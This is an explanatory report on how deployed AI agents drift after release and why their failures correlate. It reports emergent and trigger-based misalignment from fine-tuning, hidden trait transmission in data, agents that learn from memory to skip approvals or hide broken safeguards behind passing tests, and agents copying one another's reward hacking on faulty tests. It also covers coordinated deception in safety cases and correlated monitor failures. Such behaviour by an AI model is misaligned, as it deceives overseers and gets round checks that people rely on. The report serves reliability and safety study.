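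OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the new training rewards. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says that behaviour problems can now block a launch.

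Companies also change released models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

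Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code apparently did not either when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the examples matters more than the code.

Researchers still disagree about why the lesson spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that was already latent in the model, the model picks up the intent or context that the data imply, or the cause lies in the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation with an intervention. Its researchers found a few directions in the model's internal activations that bad training data from four unrelated fields had in common. If the columns of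 a matrix V are those directions, at right angles and of length one, then replacing an activation h with

h − VVᵀh

removes them. Doing this throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the directions to a model that had received no fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates instead, which would be easier to build into a training pipeline, left the rate at 26.6%. The researchers also warn that such rates depend strongly on the questions asked, so none of these percentages predicts how often a customer would see a misaligned answer.

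Updating a model on bad examples can cause damage that standard tests mostly miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen when bad examples slip into a company's training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the testers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was below 2.1% on the standard questions and 31.2% with the Python formatting.

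The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be harmless in itself. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not reliably remove the effect of training on insecure code. The classroom version of that code had seemed harmless in the earlier control experiment, but GPT-4.1 trained on it was misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. Still, a retailer that fine-tunes its agents on old chats, including a few from an employee who cheated customers, should not rely on general questions to show that the agents are aligned.

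Reading the training data may not help either. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

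### Edited instructions and settings

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The tests seem to have been accurate, but users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

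Another change was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April, which told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with this line included. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, so the word limit probably limited its reasoning.

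Most small edits are probably harmless. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar investigation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex team reran its evaluations on two months of prompt changes and found that the changes had not contributed to the reported decline. It also found that an update had added two line breaks around the description of the tools, and concluded that these made no difference. Still, the retailer cannot tell from the size of its own two edits whether they matter.

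### Serving software and compression

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model splits this calculation across many chips, rounds the numbers to save time and memory, and then picks a token. Engineers can also compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors pass through billions of operations and can reverse a close decision. For example, if an agent gives "pay" a score of 0.501 and "refuse" 0.499, a small error can change its choice.

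Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a fault caused partly by rounding. Claude computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which rounds 0.4000 and 0.4008 to the same value. The compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, converted some steps to a 32-bit format that keeps such numbers distinct. Different parts of the calculation could therefore give different tokens as the most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token from consideration.

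Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the underlying cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

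The other two faults were simpler. One sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. The other occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

| Fault | Models | Period in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began; some platforms later | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
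| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September (Opus until 28 August) | No figure given |
| Likeliest token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 4 September (Opus 3 until 12 September) | No figure given |

The rise to 16% followed a routine change on 29 August to the way Anthropic spread requests across servers. The share of users affected was higher, with about 30% of Claude Code users having at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once a conversation had reached such a server, later messages tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the average.

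Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to small groups. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score changes little. The scores were also noisy. Complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where routing errors can show up in the results.

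The Codex investigation found a smaller fault of the same type. A bug in the software that picks tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

### Hardware faults

A chip can also make an arithmetic mistake. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits during the calculations of six small language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. They ran each model 4,000 times with between one and eight flipped bits per run. One flipped bit caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight did so in 85.6%.

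Crashes were far more common than silent errors, in which the model finishes normally but produces different text. Silent errors are worse for a retailer, since nobody knows to repeat the calculation. Their frequency depended on which bit flipped. In a 32-bit number, errors in the lowest bits silently changed the output in under 1% of runs. An error in the highest bit of the exponent did so in up to 24%, because setting that bit multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. In one case, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷.

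The experiment shows what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur. It also counted any changed token as a silent error, even one that would leave a refund decision the same. Meta (2025) reports silent data corruption in about one device per thousand in its data centres, compared with a historical rate of one per million for random bit flips. If the 1,000 refund agents each ran on a separate device, the chance that at least one device was faulty would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

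Such a device may give wrong answers only for particular data, temperatures or voltages, and may start doing so after months of normal use. Meta therefore keeps checking its machines. One program tests them during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover them all. Another runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers them in days. A third looks for unusual patterns in software errors instead of running tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

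Comparing failures across many machines can reveal causes that are missed when engineers study each failure separately. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a database that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and company documents. Engineers spent days on individual crashes and initially ruled out a hardware fault because the crashes occurred in several regions. They then wrote a script to classify every crash from the previous year and found two unrelated causes: an 18-year-old software bug and a single machine that sometimes miscalculated. Several weeks of stress tests on that machine never reproduced the error, but the crashes stopped once OpenAI took it out of service. The method depended on the errors causing crashes, so it would not have detected the fault if the machine had only returned the wrong document.

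### Accumulated memory

An agent with long-term memory writes notes about past tasks and reads them before new ones, so its behaviour can change with every customer even though its weights, software and instructions are fixed.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows that this can cause harm without any attacker. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acts on high-stakes tasks without checking. In another, a request for kindness leads agents to endorse incorrect work. In a third, agents remember a legitimate repair to a software test and later hide broken safeguards behind tests that pass. The agent remembers the lesson without the circumstances in which it applied. For example, a supervisor might tell a refund agent to skip the approval step for ten practice refunds, and the agent might note only "supervisor prefers no approval step".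 A week later, it could pay a real claim for €2,000 without approval.

The failures arose both when agents wrote their notes and when they acted on them, so checking the notes alone would not be enough. More capable models were no safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. However, the researchers tested mostly one model family, over fairly short periods, in scenarios they had designed to bring out harmful effects. Their results show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

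Satisfied users can also teach an agent something false. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who reports that caffeine relieved a headache. The agent stores this as a success and may then recommend caffeine to someone for whom it is unsafe. OpenAI noticed a related effect while investigating sycophancy in GPT-4o. Users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general.

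### Drift over a long conversation or run

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a Codex session nearly fills the window, the software has the model summarise the conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. The Codex team's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as a session went through more of these summaries. Later summaries were partly summaries of earlier ones, so details could disappear in stages. The team changed the software to avoid this and advised users to keep conversations short. An AI agent handling refunds might similarly lose an exception that staff approved at the start of a long case.

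The third Claude Code fault of 2026 also removed part of a conversation. To save money when users returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic deleted the model's older reasoning. The software was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

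The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week of investigation to confirm the cause. A test that opened a session, waited an hour and then continued would have been more likely to find the bug than any number of tests on new sessions.

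A deployed system's persona can drift as well as its competence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for a month. At first it found suitable products and adjusted its stock. Later it offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. This was a single run, and employees pressed it for discounts throughout, so the length of the run may not have been the cause. A later version with better models and a second agent as its chief executive did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. This suggests that the users mattered at least as much as the improvements to the system.

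A simulation by Lam and colleagues isolates the effect of time more cleanly, but less realistically. In their model of an agent that learns from experience, each interaction shifts the agent's behaviour slightly in a random direction. Without a mechanism to correct this, behaviour moved away from its starting point faster when the agent's experiences varied more, and the difference was large after about 1,000 interactions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which reports the result, treats that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. According to the survey, no single step in such a drift looks abnormal. A monitor that compares each day with the day before could therefore miss the drift entirely.

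### Measuring internal shift

The basic tool is the regression test, a fixed set of cases that engineers rerun after every change to see whether anything has stopped working. Comparing every version with the approved one, rather than with the one before, prevents small losses from building up unnoticed. If the retailer tolerates a loss of one percentage point per update and compares each version only with the one before, ten updates that each lose half a point will all pass, and the agents will end up five points worse than the version it approved.

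It also helps to give both versions the same inputs. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% with a standard statistical test (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), the retailer would need about 2,900 cases per version if each version received different cases. If both receive the same ones, the number is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 · (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²,

where b is the share of cases that the update breaks and c is the share that it repairs. With b = 5% and c = 2%, about 600 cases are enough. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the testers should also run the old version against itself, to see how many results change when nothing else has.

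Rare faults can be easier to detect by comparing groups of requests than by measuring overall accuracy. Suppose a routing error affects 0.8% of requests and lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.32 points, and detecting that with separate cases would take about 250,000 cases per version. If the retailer sorts the results by server, about 20 requests from the affected group and 20 from the others will usually reveal the problem. The Codex team similarly linked users' complaints to the hardware that had handled their requests and ran its evaluations on each type of hardware. It found that some older machines performed slightly worse and removed them.

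How an agent works can change before its success rate does. InfoQ (2026) reports that during the 2026 complaints, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her analysis, but it is consistent with the symptoms she described. The retailer could likewise track how often its agents look up an order before paying.

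A fixed test becomes less useful when an update introduces a trigger the test does not contain, as with the fishing trips. After fine-tuning, testers should therefore add questions that resemble the new training data in wording and format. Dubiński and colleagues also found that some questions produced fewer misaligned answers as the share of insecure code rose, so a test with only a handful of questions can show the wrong trend.

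Memory and long conversations need tests that begin from an aged state, with months of notes or a nearly full context window. *MemEvoBench* does this by starting agents with a mixture of correct and misleading memories. It is harder to show that ageing caused a failure. As *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) points out, an agent that handles email may commit more violations over time because the emails have changed. The retailer could save copies of an agent's memory after 0, 100 and 1,000 customers and run the same test requests from each copy. Any difference beyond normal variation would come from the memory. Running the requests with an equally long memory of irrelevant notes would show whether the memory's content or its length was responsible.

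All of this limits what a certificate for a model's weights can guarantee. A digital fingerprint of the weight file can prove that θ is unchanged, but it would have matched throughout the Claude Code problems of 2026. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, therefore argue for assessing agents as whole systems. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same difficulty in the EU's AI Act. They say it rests on an unstated assumption that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. A certificate for the refund agents would have to list the versions of the instructions and serving software, the settings and the types of hardware, and set limits on the rest. It might cover conversations of up to 50 messages and memories up to 90 days old. Once memories passed that age, the retailer would have to clear the memory or test again.

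## Failures that happen together

The 1,000 refund agents share the same weights, instructions and serving software, so most of the changes described so far could reach all of them at once. In the earlier example, each copy had a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of starting to pay every claim. The average is one failure a day, whether the copies fail independently or a common cause makes them all fail together on one day in 1,000.

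If the copies fail independently, about 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and 8% have three or more. Ten or more copies fail on the same day about once in nine million days.

Testing a single copy cannot distinguish independent failures from a common cause, because the copy would fail about once in 1,000 days either way. Running the whole fleet for a month can mislead, because a fleet that can fail all at once would probably look more reliable. Independent copies would produce about 30 failures in 30 days, while copies with the common cause would have a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) of producing none.

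Most real fleets lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, the variance of the daily number of failures is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ],

where n is the number of copies and p is each copy's chance of failing. With 1,000 copies and p = 0.001, the variance is about 1 when ρ is 0 and 999 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 already makes it eleven times as large as under independence.

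### Joint failure and the beta factor

The missing quantity is the joint failure probability, the chance that several components fail at the same time. For two copies A and B,

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails | A has failed).

If two systems each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is one in a million, but if a common cause makes them always fail together, it is one in 1,000. *Monoculture* is the usual word for many organisations relying on the same or similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes judging a set of models by their joint failure probability as well as by each model's own error rate. The paper's examples include loan applications, where someone wrongly rejected by one bank's model gains little by trying another bank if its model makes the same mistake.

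Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate joint failures, the beta-factor model, which they apply to redundant equipment such as backup pumps. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause disabling all the components. For k components,

P(all k fail) ≈ β · p + ((1 − β) · p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.001, the formula gives these chances of total failure on a given day:

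| Components | β = 0 | β = 5% | β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even when β is small, the probability that all components fail together is at least β · p, however many components are added. With β at 5%, a third component barely reduces that probability.

Engineers estimate the model's β from long records of past failures, which a retailer with a new agent does not have. The model also covers only failures that affect one system or the whole fleet, but many shared faults affect part of a fleet. For example, the routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

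### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure in software through N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

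Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. One possible explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder and mislead people in the same way. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless.

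Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting configurations passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

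Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failed inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131. About 68% of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, while the others failed on 416 inputs on average, close to the worst trio's 419. Voting doesn't remove a fault that two programs in a trio share, because they outvote the correct one. The experiment used only one specification, so the proportions could be quite different for others.

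### Copies of one model

The refund agents are less independent than those programs because they all run on the same weights. Their answers can still differ, since language models choose tokens partly at random. But all copies draw from the same probabilities, so their answers are likely to differ only when the model gives more than one answer a substantial probability. If the model gives a high probability to accepting a forged receipt as genuine, asking another copy will rarely help.

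*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts a number on this. Its researchers had agents forecast the answers to 50 questions and measured how strongly the errors of agents running on the same model were correlated. The average correlation was 0.68. A standard formula converts such a figure into an effective number of independent forecasters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ).

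Ten agents whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. As the number of agents grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ, so even 1,000 copies would be equivalent to only 1.5. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Refund claims usually have a correct answer that the agent could find, so the 0.68 figure may not apply to them.

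### Models that make the same mistakes

A retailer could instead buy models from different companies. To test how different such models are, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, a public leaderboard covering 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

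Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buyers will naturally shortlist the most accurate models, which are also the ones most likely to err together.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the difference is legitimate, since 20 competent recruiters would also agree that many applicants were unsuitable.

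Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two refund agents that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82% of claims by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

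Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and κ still rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. The researchers leave the cause open, but a plausible reason is that developers train on much of the same public text.

Recent studies find similar overlap in specialised tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between different forecasting models. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent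 ones, close to the paper's estimate of 1.3.

These percentages depend on the baseline. If one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, models with nothing in common would still choose it more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the choice of models matters too. OpenAI's models on HELM did not look correlated when compared only with one another, but they did once more varied models were included. The first comparison contained so few disagreements that the statistical baseline attributed the shared errors to difficult questions. A retailer that compares three models from one supplier could therefore wrongly conclude that their errors are unrelated.

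### Shared suppliers

Models sold under different brand names may not be different systems. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A retailer that used one model to check the other would have caught almost none of their shared errors.

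Systems can also fail together because they share a supplier, even if their models reason differently. OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 reached nearly every GPT-4o conversation in ChatGPT within two days. The refund agents all depend on one model provider, one payment service and one order database. An outage or faulty update at any of these could stop or mislead all 1,000 copies, even though the retailer had no part in the decision that caused it.

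### One power cut and a fleet of robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, encountered the same unusual condition at the same time.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo then paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

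City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three of the cars hindered emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and fire crews found their way blocked when they were called to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Waymo had told the state regulator in January only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

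The number of cars involved is unclear. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited Waymo's data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The larger number probably counts stops, so it may include the same car more than once.

This failure came from the queue the cars shared, so a test of one car at one dark junction would have missed it. That car would usually have crossed, or waited briefly for an answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At five requests a minute, no car waits long, but at 40 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 30 minutes to reach the front. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car,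 so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

The refund agents have the same weakness if they pass unfamiliar claims to staff. Handing over a hard case is a sensible precaution for one agent, but it will fail if a new type of claim reaches all 1,000 agents on the same morning, because they will all pass their claims to staff at once.

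Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the number of requests. However, the update is also an internal shift that reaches every car at once, so a mistake in it would be a new common cause of failure.

### Failures that spread between agents

Copies can also fail together because one agent influences the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to make the code pass and told the agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

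Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating began in those teams without a planted example. In the opening round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

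Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against copying. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy both because the "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows them a method that works, which remains useful after a rejection.

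To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. With warnings from honest agents, the final share was only 12%. On the second problem, no agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

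Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result for one of a company's models does not show how its others will behave.

All the tasks were programming problems that an agent could pass only by cheating, which probably made the agents more likely to cheat than they would be in most work. Still, the refund retailer could easily create similar conditions. Suppose its agents consult a log of earlier cases, and one has split a large payment to avoid the approval step. If the payment software marked that case "completed", every agent that reads the log would see both the method and an apparent approval. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because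 the test would contain no such log.

### When failures give no warning

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains why correlated failures matter so much to a developer who must argue that a system is safe. An "infraction", in the paper's terms, is any breach of the behaviour that the argument relies on. In its example, watchdog models check an agent's actions, and a catastrophe requires three models to misbehave at the same time.

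Suppose each of three models commits an infraction on one task in 1,000, independently of the others. All three will fail together on about one task in a billion. If conditions change and each model's rate rises to one in 100, they will fail together on about one task in a million. The models would then commit about 30,000 infractions for every joint failure, so a developer who counts infractions and widens the release in stages would notice the rise before a joint failure became likely.

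Correlated infractions may occur without earlier warning signs. Three models that share a flaw may behave perfectly until an input triggers it, and then all fail on the same task. In the worst case Clymer and colleagues consider, AI systems deliberately behave well until they can all misbehave together. The researchers therefore want developers to list the possible causes of correlated infractions and show that each one is unlikely. They concede that nobody can be sure such a list is complete.

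Their argument depends on somebody noticing the small failures and recognising them as failures. The San Francisco power cut suggests a further difficulty, because earlier, smaller outages had reassured Waymo instead of warning it, even though nothing about the cars' behaviour was hidden. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in those outages, as one would expect from a queue, which causes little delay until requests outnumber the people answering them.

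### Safeguards with the same weakness

Developers often rely on several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the rate is still 10%. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between by attributing a share of each safeguard's failures to a common cause. If that share is a tenth, all ten fail together about 1% of the time. The nine extra safeguards then reduce the failure rate by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a billion if failures were independent.

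Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for aligning AI systems (making them act as their developers intend) against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all suit today's training methods, and these three techniques share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Six of the seven could fail if a model drew dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

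Two other techniques complement each other better. In one, AI systems debate each other before a judge, and in the other, researchers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Together they cover most of the seven conditions, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

These are the judgements of two researchers, who describe their analysis as exploratory. The analysis doesn't measure how often any technique fails, and it is not fully consistent. The summary table lists one technique, iterated amplification, as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both.

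Goel and colleagues measured a narrower case, in which one language model marks another's answers. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% of the time, against 51% for the Llama model). If a retailer's payment checker resembles its refund agent, the checker will probably approve some of the agent's mistakes for the same reason the agent made them.

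### How much diversity helps

The natural response to shared failures is to make the components different. Clymer and colleagues propose training watchdog models on different data and expect that developers can easily verify whether this works. The evidence on language models supports the proposal more than the expectation that it will be easy to verify.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. They compared the gain in reliability from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that gain, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%.

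Nogueira and colleagues found that the benefit of diversity depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or the style of the prompt. Ron and colleagues also found that programs written in different languages often failed together. In 81 of the 146 pairs where both programs sometimes failed, they failed on exactly the same inputs. A retailer that gives half its agents differently worded instructions therefore probably does little to stop them failing together.

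Choosing models that behave differently from one another looks more promising. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses only the outputs of 38 models to estimate how similarly they produce their answers. The estimate predicted shared failures on ten benchmarks, beyond what the models' capability could explain. Groups of models chosen using the estimate agreed on a wrong answer less often than equally capable groups, and their majority votes were right more often. The researchers describe their set of models as narrow.

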